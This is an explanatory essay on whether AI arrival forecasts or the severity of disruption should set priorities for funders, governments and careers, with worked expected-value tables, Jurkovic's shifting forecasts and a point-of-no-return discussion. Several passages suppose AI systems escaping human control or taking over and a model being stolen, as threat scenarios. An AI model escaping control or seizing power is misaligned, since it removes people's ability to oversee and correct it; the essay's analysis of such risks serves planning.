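# Whether AI timelines or the severity of disruption should set priorities

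## What timelines and severity mean, and how they enter a decision

Governments draft laws to prepare for advanced AI, philanthropic funders pay for research on it, and individuals choose degrees and jobs with it in mind. They don't have enough money or time for every worthwhile project, and they disagree about how to rank them. Some ask how soon powerful AI will arrive and favour projects that will produce results by then. Others ask how severe the disruption will be, whenever it comes, and favour projects that would limit the worst of it.

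A funder at the end of 2026 might have to choose between two projects: a two-year effort to write detailed plans for reducing AI risks with existing techniques, and a ten-year effort to build a community of AI safety researchers in China. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists the first as work that gains most if AI arrives soon, and the second as work that gains if AI arrives late. The note comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If AI transforms the world in 2030, the ten-year project will be only about a third complete, but if that happens in 2045, the plans may concern techniques that nobody uses any more.

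So the funder seems to need a date, but also needs to consider how bad things could get and how much of the harm each project could prevent. Suppose the two-year project were about retraining redundant office workers and the ten-year one about preventing a war between nuclear powers. The funder might reasonably prefer an even chance of finishing the second in time to near certainty of finishing the first.

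### What is supposed to arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and it depends heavily on which level is chosen. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI more precisely in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives the results of a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, sets a higher bar. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical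 occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A system that met RAND's definition would therefore not meet this one if it existed only in a laboratory or was too expensive to run.

The term "AGI" is vague enough that people now disagree about whether it already exists. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that this is debatable.

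Transformative AI is a different sort of target because it is defined only by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ord's rough markers are that AI could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to suffer serious disruption. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is therefore also a forecast about severity, since it gives the year in which the disruption passes a certain size.

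Whatever the level, a timeline should be a spread of probabilities over years. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 40% chance of arriving from 2029 to 2036, and a 40% chance from 2037 to 2056, and leaves the last 10% for later or never. The median is 2036, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2056, leaving 10% on either side. Someone who hears only "2036" will probably imagine a year or two either way, although this forecaster thinks it as likely as not that AI comes later, perhaps by decades. Ord complains that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. The single most likely year is no better as a summary, because forecasts of this kind usually rise quickly to a peak and then fall slowly, which puts the peak before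 the median. In one forecast that Ord discusses, the chance of arrival by the peak year was only 27%.

### Three dates under one word

Even with the level fixed, "arrival" could mean any of three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is existence, when some system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people use the capability in common products or ways of working. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable on a significant scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

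Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, governments and daily life, determines how much time passes between the first stage and the last. It can be slow. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The two figures measure different things, since opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new power source. Sarma and colleagues still warn against assuming that the old delays will recur, because software spreads over existing networks and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

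Takeoff speed, by contrast, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extremely rapid by historical standards. The two measures can diverge. AI inside a laboratory might quickly far surpass human ability while the economy outside looked much as before, leaving outsiders with little evidence of the change.

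The date the funder should care about depends on the harm. As Sarma and colleagues note, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one can buy it. Mass unemployment, however, can't happen until employers adopt AI.

### Kinds and degrees of severity

Severity is how large, lasting and reversible the harm or upheaval is, whenever it comes. The harm may be job loss, as in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where the AI company Anthropic matches many of its recommendations to the severity of disruption in the labour market. It may also be concentration of power, which in its extreme form means, for Forethought, a handful of people controlling most of the world's resources. Severity also covers catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, and, beyond those, extinction.

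These outcomes do not fall into a simple order of severity. Job loss might affect more people than many disasters, but a government could soften it with money. Concentration of power might kill nobody, but whoever held the power would be well placed to stop anyone from undoing it. Even a catastrophe with billions of survivors could have effects that outlast the rebuilding, because the survivors might, as Forethought suggests, be less democratic, less open-minded about morality and less inclined to cooperate.

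In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) made an early attempt to grade AI by its effect on society. At minimum, they require the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that once it has happened, no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available. They then distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is.

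- **Narrowly transformative AI** could bring such a change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
- **Transformative AI** could change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do this on a scale that shows up as a radical shift in measures of human progress and well-being. The comparison is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

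The labels need some care because forecasters who speak of transformative AI without qualification usually mean something close to the top level here. The levels also don't measure harm. Electricity sits in the middle of the scale, and few people would want it gone. Requiring irreversibility has the awkward result that a deep but temporary collapse in employment would not count at all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems for the same reason, since they think society can largely reverse it. The scale does capture the possibility that AI could permanently change the world in one domain, or even in most, without matching people in all of them.

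A more recent measure is the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade; electricity is at level 8, of the century; agriculture is at level 9, of the millennium; and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel how likely AI is to be at each level in 2040. The panel therefore estimates how large the change will be by a given year, whereas forecasters answering the usual timeline question estimate when a change of a given size will happen. A forecaster with a complete view could make either estimate.

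Everyday vocabulary makes it easy to slide from one question to the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used the terms "near-term" and "long-term" for problems with AI, and found four distinctions run together:

- **capability**: whether the problem comes from present systems or much more advanced ones;
- **impact**: whether the consequences are immediate or reach far into the future;
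- **certainty**: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate;
- **extremity**: how large the effects might be.

These often go together but need not. For example, ordinary AI applications that need a lot of data may be changing what people expect of privacy, and that change could last for generations.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example is an exchange from 2016. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey evidence that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon, so Etzioni had answered a claim about severity with one about timelines. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger at the time.

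### Putting date and severity into one sum

A date and a degree of severity can both enter a decision through an expected value, that is, an average over possible outcomes in which each counts in proportion to its probability. For an intervention (a law, a research project, a career choice) it looks like this:

V = Σ p(t) × S(t) × r(t)

Σ means adding up the product for every possible arrival date t. The first term, p(t), is the probability that AI arrives at that date, which comes from the timeline. "Arrival" should mean whichever stage sets off the harm in question.

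Severity enters the decision through S(t), the difference in value between things going well and going badly if AI arrives at time t. S depends on t because the same technology might do more damage in one decade than in another. Estimating S requires a common unit for jobs, freedoms and lives, which no forecast provides, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about S.

The last term, r(t), is the share of those stakes that the intervention would save, compared with what would have happened without it. The share is small or zero for dates within the intervention's lead time, the interval between when it starts and when it takes effect. It is also small wherever other people would have solved the problem anyway.

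Multiplying S by r gives what Forethought calls leverage, the good an effort does if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. The note works this out for two kinds of effort. For efforts that make AI systems less likely to seize control from humanity, leverage is the reduction in that probability multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth one hundredth of that value. For efforts that would improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing a coup that relies on AI, leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

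Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. In the simplest case, the book does no good if AI arrives within those five years and the same amount of good whenever it arrives after them. The book's expected value is then about 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

The figures below for the funder's choice are invented, except the probabilities, which come from the imaginary forecaster above. The calculation omits the remaining 10% probability, which covers arrival after 2056 or never, and treats both projects as addressing the same harm.

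| AI arrives | Probability | Stakes | Share saved by two-year project | Share saved by ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2028 | 10% | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2029–2036 | 40% | 100 | 2% | 0% |
| 2037–2056 | 40% | 100 | 1% | 5% |

The two-year project is worth 0.8 from the middle row and 0.4 from the bottom row, for a total of 1.2. The ten-year project is worth 2.0, though it has at best an even chance of being ready in time. If the funder becomes more worried about early arrival and moves 20 percentage points of probability from the bottom row to the middle, the two-year project rises to 1.4, the ten-year project falls to 1.0, and the order reverses. The order also reverses if the probabilities stay the same but the stakes in the middle row triple because arrival in those years would be more dangerous. The two-year project is then worth 2.8, and the ten-year project is still worth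 2.0.

Tripling the stakes in every row, however, gives 3.6 against 6.0, so the ten-year project keeps its lead. Severity that is greater by the same factor at every date is a reason to spend more on AI and less on, say, malaria, but it cannot change the order of two projects that address the same harm. Severity can change the order of two projects only if it differs between dates or the projects address different harms. Timelines cannot change the order either if one project would do more good than the other whenever AI arrived.

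## The case for letting the arrival date decide

People who put the date first argue that preparation takes a long time. A law needs drafting, a majority and an agency to enforce it, and a new field of research needs teachers before it can have students. If AI arrives before the work takes effect, the work does little good, however serious the problem was. A funder needs at least a rough date to judge whether there is time to finish, and can't judge that from the severity of the disruption alone.

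Work that finishes after AGI arrives may come too late to help, because an AI system has already escaped human control or a small group has used one to take power. If things have gone well instead, AI can do the remaining work faster and more cheaply than people can. The researcher Nikola Jurkovic made this point in a December 2024 post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which advised people to concentrate on what has to happen before AGI, because "AGI can do the rest".

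On this view, the arrival date settles many choices between a quick project and a slow one. A safety researcher, for example, might have to choose between joining an AI company and helping to build a public body that tests AI systems. At the company, the work might affect the next model. The public body needs staff, legal powers and a reputation before any company has to listen to it, though it might then restrain all of them for decades. Jurkovic leans towards the company, advising researchers who stay outside to multiply the importance of their research by the probability that a company will use it.

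The funder's choice between plans for existing techniques and a new community of researchers also depends on when advanced AI arrives. So does a campaigner's choice between lobbying for a bill now and training students who might be running ministries in twenty years. If advanced AI is only two years away, those students will still be studying when it arrives.

The arrival date also affects how burdensome precautions should be. Until March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had supported policies that nobody would regret, such as independent testing of AI models, better monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 405*). These would help whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040, but Clark thought they would almost certainly not be enough if it came by 2027. In that case, governments might need to require outside testing before release,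 and companies might need security so strict that it made their employees miserable. If powerful AI then came late, these measures would have slowed progress for years and perhaps turned people against precautions.

### Jurkovic's forecasts, 2024 to 2026

Jurkovic's posts show what planning by the arrival date involves, because the estimated date moved twice. In the 2024 post, Jurkovic gave a median estimate of three years until AGI, or about the end of 2027, and defined AGI as a system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In the post's year-by-year scenario, AI agents would handle multi-day coding tasks by the end of 2026 and make up most of the leading company's effective workforce from 2027. That left about two years in which human researchers would do most of the work, and Jurkovic thought the main priority for those years was to find safe ways of handing research over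 to AI.

Given the same timeline, the advice to individuals was to try to join the few organisations with influence over the outcome, or to become the people officials and company leaders call with questions. The advice was also to skip preparatory steps, so anyone planning to spend a year at an ordinary machine-learning firm to qualify for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company straight away.

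On 12 February 2026, Jurkovic added a note that moved the median to the end of 2029. The predictions for 2025 had been a little too high, and the progress that did occur had changed the world less than expected. Jurkovic still stood by the recommendations.

On 5 November METR, which evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it unusual access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eight days later a new post by Jurkovic (2026), *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gave a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if nobody slowed development. On 17 November a further note on the old post put the AGI median back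 at about the end of 2027.

The argument of the new post runs as follows. During 2027 AI will probably automate much of AI research and so accelerate it dramatically. The leading company may not have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, by the time this happens. In a substantial share of those cases, the only way to avoid catastrophe is a pause or a strict limit on the pace of development, and it would have to begin within 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical people in AI safety, Jurkovic thinks, are working on plans that won't pay off that soon. They should probably switch to one of three strategies:

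- persuading AI companies to pause or slow down sharply without government involvement;
- lobbying California for a law or executive order to the same effect;
- lobbying the federal government for one, if a sufficiently serious AI incident occurs within six months.

Technical people have a wider choice. They can develop the measurements that a pause would depend on, look for evidence of danger inside the companies, or continue alignment research in case superintelligence does come soon.

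This is a lot to build on one assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations. Jurkovic's main reason for the change also came from Jurkovic's own employer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists Jurkovic among METR's contributors. Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed the findings at first but soon had doubts about what people were inferring from them. The assessment concerns how far AI accelerates AI research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that it contains no evidence on whether a system that excelled at AI research would soon surpass experts in everything else, which is the step that people with later forecasts usually dispute.

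Other forecasts moved about as much. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the presenter Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why experts now expected AGI later than they had a year before, but the mood had swung back towards earlier dates by the time the video came out.

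Suppose someone who followed each of Jurkovic's revisions was considering a three-year project to set up a testing institute. In December 2024 the project would have looked pointless, because the institute would have been ready just as AGI arrived. In February 2026 it would have looked reasonable, with the institute opening about ten months before the new median. By November it would have looked pointless again, with nine months of work done and more than two years to go. If the same person had ignored the forecasts and started in December 2024, the institute would have been nearly two-thirds built by then.

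The revisions would have affected someone who had taken a job at an AI company because of the first post much less. The February revision gave no reason to leave, and the November post asks people at the companies to help outside assessors, which they could do without changing jobs. The revisions seriously disrupted only projects whose lead time was close to the estimated time remaining.

Jurkovic's first and last forecasts also name the same year but lead to different advice. In 2024 the post left the AI safety community off its list of important players, on the grounds that outsiders without money or connections would have little influence. In 2026 Jurkovic wanted outsiders to lobby the government of California. Part of the difference is that only one year remained, compared with three in 2024. But the advice also depends on a political judgement about whether a governor will listen, and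 people who agree on the date may well disagree about that.

### Is there time for a master's degree?

The newsletter Multiplier considers a smaller decision in the post "Timelines to what?". Someone who wants to work on AI policy can take an entry-level job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable until 2036. After that, experience would matter more and the degree would make no difference.

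Suppose the median forecast for transformative AI is the end of 2033, and work done after that date doesn't count. Starting now gives seven years of work. Taking the degree first leaves five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, so the total is also seven.

Considering a range of possible arrival dates breaks the tie. The probabilities below are invented, but they have the same median. The last two columns show the value of the work done before AI arrives or 2036 ends, measured in years of entry-level work.

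| Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Start work now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| End of 2031 | 25% | 5 | 4.2 |
| End of 2033 | 20% | 7 | 7 |
| After 2036 | 45% | 10 | 11.2 |
| **Expected value** | | **7.35** | **7.49** |

The degree now comes out slightly ahead, as it does with the spread that Multiplier uses. The calculation with the median left out the years from 2034 to 2036, when a graduate would still be benefiting from the degree in almost half of cases.

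Both calculations assume that work counts equally in every year before AI arrives and not at all afterwards, which is hard to believe. People have probably already made some of the most important decisions, and will make others when the first really dangerous systems appear. If humanity survives those systems, it will still have to decide what to do with the technology. Multiplier therefore focuses on when the important decisions will be made, using a distribution of "decision importance" endorsed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. It puts 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This is noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for the technology, which gives roughly an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031.

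Someone who starts work now is present for all 60 points of importance up to 2036 (15 + 25 + 20). The graduate misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 times the remaining 45, or 63. The degree is again the better choice, by a somewhat larger margin.

The degree still comes out only three points ahead. It adds 40% to those 45 points, a gain of 18, but loses the 15 points that fall before 2029. Starting now would be better if slightly more than two points moved from the later years to the period before 2029, and nobody can estimate the importance of future decisions that precisely.

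The answer also flips if work does more good in early-arrival cases. *Multiplier* gives work before 2029 three times the weight because of its greater leverage, and the comparison becomes 90 to 63 in favour of starting now. The paper says the factor of three may be totally wrong, since it comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, but any factor above 1.2 would still favour starting now.

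The median method is crude, but it puts the degree ahead only if the median is later than 2033. With a median at the end of 2029, starting now gives three years of work and the degree gives 1.4. With a median at the end of 2027, starting now gives one year and the degree gives none. Each of Jurkovic's forecasts therefore favors starting now, and someone making this choice could have ignored all the revisions.

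### Planning for an early arrival

Planning for the median means accepting an even chance of being unprepared. Some people who fear human extinction find that absurd, and propose planning for the date by which AI has a 10% chance of arriving. They borrow Stuart Russell's analogy that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 or 15 years, nobody would wait until the landing was more likely than not to start preparing. Under this rule, the imaginary forecaster whose median was 2036 would have two years to prepare instead of ten, because that forecaster gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

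Whether the rule is good depends on how much less good a project does when it is rushed. Suppose a team can finish a full version of its project by the median date or a rushed version by the 10% date. The full version has a 50% chance of being ready in time, and the rushed one has a 90% chance. Rushing is worthwhile if the rushed version does more than about 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9) as much good as the full one. A set of emergency plans might pass that test, but a programme to train senior officials would not, because two years of training isn't enough to produce a senior official.

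The danger of extinction, the usual argument for the rule, doesn't affect this calculation, because stakes that are equally high at every date can't change which of the two versions ranks higher. High stakes might bring the team more money, and so let it finish early without cutting corners, but they don't make 10% the right figure. The sensible planning date will be earlier than the 10% date for some projects and much later for others.

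Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reasons similarly. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and considers it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity will lose control of its future that year. He still thinks that any plan that assumes more time is not a good plan.

### When it becomes too late

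Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose dates moved so much in early 2026, has argued that planners should care about the point of no return, after which nobody can stop the future from going wrong, and not about the year when someone builds AGI or the year when an AI kills people. That point may come before AGI, and well before AI dramatically affects economic growth.

Theft is one way this could happen. Kokotajlo is one of the forecasters behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November update from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If an American company trains one that soon, the forecasters think China could probably steal the recipe, and perhaps the model itself. After that, a pause by American companies alone could not hold the technology back, even if the stolen system took another year to do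 any damage.

Jurkovic's November argument depends on such a gap. The median forecast for superintelligence was early 2028, but the pause had to begin between about May and November 2027. A campaigner who planned to finish by early 2028 would have been several months too late.

The point of no return usually makes the relevant date earlier, while Greenblatt's decision importance puts much of the weight after the technology arrives. The difference depends mainly on what happens once AI surpasses people. If AI takes control, human decisions matter only before that moment, but if people stay in charge, many of the largest decisions come later. A planner's dates therefore depend partly on how likely the planner thinks a takeover is, which is a judgement about severity. They also depend on which harm is being considered, since mass unemployment, for example, has no obvious point of no return.

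Forecasts of this point are also hard to check. Once an AI product is on sale, people can compare what it does with a prediction. But Mowshowitz expects the loss of control to be gradual, with no single act that triggers it, so the point might pass without anybody noticing. In 2030, a forecaster who had predicted it for 2027 could still believe the prediction was right.

### The median as a deadline

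The most common complaint about putting the date first is that people treat a forecast as a deadline and drop projects that would finish after it. The title of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, probably encouraged this. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose the single year they considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. They thought AGI more likely than not to come after 2027, so a reader who cancelled everything due in 2028 would have misunderstood them.

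Treating a forecast's median as a deadline can lead to poor choices, because very little changes on the day the median passes. The forecaster with a median of 2036 gave a 40% chance of arrival between 2037 and 2056, or about two percentage points a year if spread evenly. At that rate, a project that finishes at the end of 2036 has a 50% chance of being in time, and one that finishes four years later has a 42% chance. The later project is the better choice if it would do a fifth more good, but someone who treats 2036 as a deadline would rule it out without comparing the two.

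People who make this complaint often accept that AI may come soon. In an interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord agreed that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages and that governments still take the possibility too lightly. But he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and wanted people to specialise in different time horizons. One of the two participants in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* similarly argues that the effort to prevent human extinction as a whole puts too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

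Defenders can reply that these complaints are about using forecasts badly. Someone who multiplies a project's value by its chance of finishing in time will keep many projects that finish after the median arrival date. That is true, but it weakens the case for letting the date decide. The more widely a forecast spreads its probability over the years, the less the date distinguishes one project from another, and the more the choice depends on how much good each would do. Jurkovic can ask most non-technical people to change course only because the November forecast puts so much probability on the next year or two. Even under that forecast, there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives after early 2028. If everyone took the advice, very few people would be preparing for a later arrival.

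A better reply is that wrongly expecting early arrival does less harm than wrongly expecting late arrival. Someone who works on a pause in 2027 and finds that nothing has happened can start a ten-year project in 2028. For the forecaster with the 2036 median, the delay would lower that project's chance of being in time by about two percentage points. But if AI arrives early, someone who started the ten-year project in 2027 has lost the only year in which a pause could have helped. This is a strong reason to do the urgent work first when a forecast gives a substantial chance of very early arrival.

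But people can make the same argument every year. Someone who accepted it in December 2024 and again in November 2026 has put off the ten-year project for two years, and may find next year's forecast just as alarming. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, but also rejects any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

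## The case that the scale of disruption matters more than the date

Anyone who has twice put off a ten-year project because of an alarming forecast may start to suspect that forecasts are a poor guide. Plenty of people who work on AI safety think the field spends too much time on dates. They have at least four different reasons:

- The stakes are so high that people should act whether AI arrives in 5 years or in 20.
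- A better estimate of the date would rarely change what anyone does.
- Serious disruption will come in stages, and much of it will come before anything called AGI.
- Even the forecasts that people call "long" now leave so little time that preparation has to start.

People often conflate these claims, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest. The claim about "long" forecasts relies on the dates in them, not on the severity of disruption.

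### Stakes that are high at every date

A blogger who wrote a post a day in November 2025 argued that it doesn't matter whether superintelligence comes in 5 years or 20, or whether progress first stalls for a decade, because it will almost certainly come before 2080, within the blogger's lifetime. In the blogger's view, nobody knows how to make something smarter than people without endangering everyone, and researchers can start work on that problem today.

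This argument needs very little forecasting. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns against superintelligence, uses the physicist Leo Szilard as an example. Szilard was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions and saw that they would be important, but he could not have named the year of the first bomb. The argument is also persuasive. The blogger found that many people who doubted "AGI in X years" became concerned once they heard that it would come in their lifetime.

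The scale of disruption helps little in choosing between projects, though, because if the stakes are equally high at every date, they don't change the ranking of projects with the same aim. A funder choosing between a research community in China and plans for existing techniques would learn only that both are extremely valuable.

Some plans also make sense only if there is enough time to carry them out. One commenter pointed out that if superintelligence were far enough off, humanity could first use gene editing or brain implants to make some people much more intelligent, and leave alignment to them. That plan is hopeless if superintelligence is two years away. The blogger called the argument a first approximation and granted that more specific timelines matter a lot for most technical work.

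The argument supports ranking the danger high among the world's problems, even at a modest probability. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that a 10% chance of AGI this century is enough to put alignment at or near the top, for anyone who also thinks that AGI would be a huge event and that aligning it looks hard.

### Three projects and two degrees of severity

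Severity can change how projects rank when it affects some more than others. Suppose a government is comparing three proposals that cost the same: a retraining scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, an institute that tests AI systems, and a plan for shutting down data centres in an emergency. All three are equally likely to be ready in time, so the arrival date doesn't affect the comparison. In the moderate case, which has a 90% probability and stakes of 100, many people lose their jobs and AI systems cause repairable accidents. In the severe case, which has a 10% probability and stakes of 1,000, AI systems escape human control and nobody can undo the damage. All these numbers are invented.

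| Project | Share saved, moderate case | Share saved, severe case | Value | Value if all stakes triple | Value if only the severe stakes triple | Value if the severe case is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining scheme | 4% | 0% | 3.6 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Testing institute | 2% | 1% | 2.8 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Shutdown plan | 0% | 2% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The value of the retraining scheme, for instance, is 90% × 100 × 4%, or 3.6. If all the stakes triple, so do all the values, and the scheme still ranks first. But the tripling could change what the government chooses to fund. If spending the same money on malaria would do 5 units of good, the government would at first prefer that to any of the three projects, but after the tripling it would prefer any of them to malaria.

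If only the severe case gets worse, the order of priorities reverses. The government then does more good by working on loss of control than on unemployment, even though its best plan would be useless nine times out of ten. The order also reverses if the severe case becomes twice as likely. Two ministers who agree on when AI will arrive could therefore want different policies if they disagree about how bad or how likely the severe case is.

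The decision now depends on a number nobody can measure. All three projects are worth the same when the stakes in the severe case are 1,800, and above that the shutdown plan is worth the most. Someone who counts only people alive today might put that figure thousands of times lower than someone who also counts every generation that extinction would prevent. If the figure is high enough, the shutdown plan is worth the most even when the severe case is extremely unlikely. Nobody will ever find out how many lost jobs are as bad as a lost civilisation, whereas people will eventually find out whether a forecast of the date was right, even if the forecast was poor.

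In practice the date would matter here too. Officials could write a shutdown plan in months, but a retraining scheme would take longer because it needs colleges, teachers and a budget. If a forecast halved the scheme's chance of being ready, its value would fall from 3.6 to 1.8, below the plan's 2.0, even if the expected severity stayed the same.

Total spending also depends on the date. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that if the probability of AGI within ten years doubles, a funder can justify spending twice as much on a result that would be useful only if AGI arrives in that period. In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the stakes.

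The choice of harm also affects which dates a planner should care about. Forethought thinks that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI fully automates AI research in 2 to 10 years. Efforts to improve a future without a takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation takes more than 10 years.

### Would a better date change anyone's plans?

In 2022 a policy researcher at OpenAI with about a decade of experience in AI policy could recall few cases in which a more confident timeline would have helped much. The difference between 1 year and 100 would matter, but across the range people seriously debate, what needs doing stays about the same: rigorously assessing the risks of existing systems, getting companies to coordinate, bringing competent people into government, and beginning to regulate.

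The researcher's best evidence is a correct forecast that didn't help much with preparation. The researcher and some colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022. It did, but they still had to study each system when it appeared, because they could not have anticipated some of the risks, and they had to persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. This is one organisation's experience over two years, with systems that left time to learn from mistakes. Advance warning would be more useful before a system that left no such time.

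*Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that it matters whether the chance of AGI by 2050 is 1% or more than 10%, but much less whether it is one third or two thirds. On this view, it matters even less whether a forecast gives 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, or 30% by 2030 and 80% by 2050.

A rough calculation supports the last of these claims. Suppose a fast project helps only if AGI arrives by 2030, and a slow one helps only if it arrives between 2030 and 2050. Under the more cautious forecast, the fast project is better if it would do at least 2.3 times as much good as the slow one (35 ÷ 15). Under the other forecast, it would have to do about 1.7 times as much (50 ÷ 30). Switching forecasts therefore changes the decision only if the fast project would do between 1.7 and 2.3 times as much good, even though early arrival is twice as likely under one forecast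 as under the other.

Someone replied by asking about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. Informed people now disagree by nearly half that gap. Jurkovic's median for AGI is about the end of 2027, and Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038.

John Wentworth's *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) makes a narrower claim, about alignment research only. Implementing, testing and deploying the best existing idea would take about 18 months, and probably less than 6 months if the project didn't overrun. If takeoff is further away than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100. Recruitment has a longer horizon, because a brilliant young person may need three to five years of study before making important progress. But the advice is the same for any date more than about five years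 away.

Wentworth grants that timelines matter when there is a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months. In 2022, Wentworth could say that most forecasters were very confident there was no such chance, but some now think there is. Jurkovic's median forecast for superintelligence is early 2028, which is less than 18 months away. Kokotajlo, in a forecast that Ord discusses, gave a 10% chance that within a year AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

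An alignment researcher who believes these forecasts has to consider putting the best existing idea into practice now. One who shares Ord's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI in the next three years can probably keep looking for a better idea. So researchers need a forecast to decide whether they can ignore timelines. But AI can also speed up engineering, and Wentworth agreed that this would shrink the window. If it has shrunk to, say, three months, even Jurkovic's forecast leaves time for research.

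Daniel Paleka objected that the date is also evidence about the technology. If dangerous AI comes within 10 years, it will probably resemble today's models. If it takes 10 to 30 years, it may have a different design, and methods for understanding today's models may fail on it. Wentworth replied that researchers should ask about the design directly, since the design that succeeds first determines the date, not the reverse. Adam Jermyn found a case where the date does affect the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take much longer, leaving time to discover a more efficient kind of system.

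### Why policy work depends more on dates

Zach Stein-Perlman had a different worry in the same discussion, that readers would take "timelines rarely matter to alignment research" to mean "timelines rarely matter". Stein-Perlman thought that people who work on policy find timelines quite relevant to decisions.

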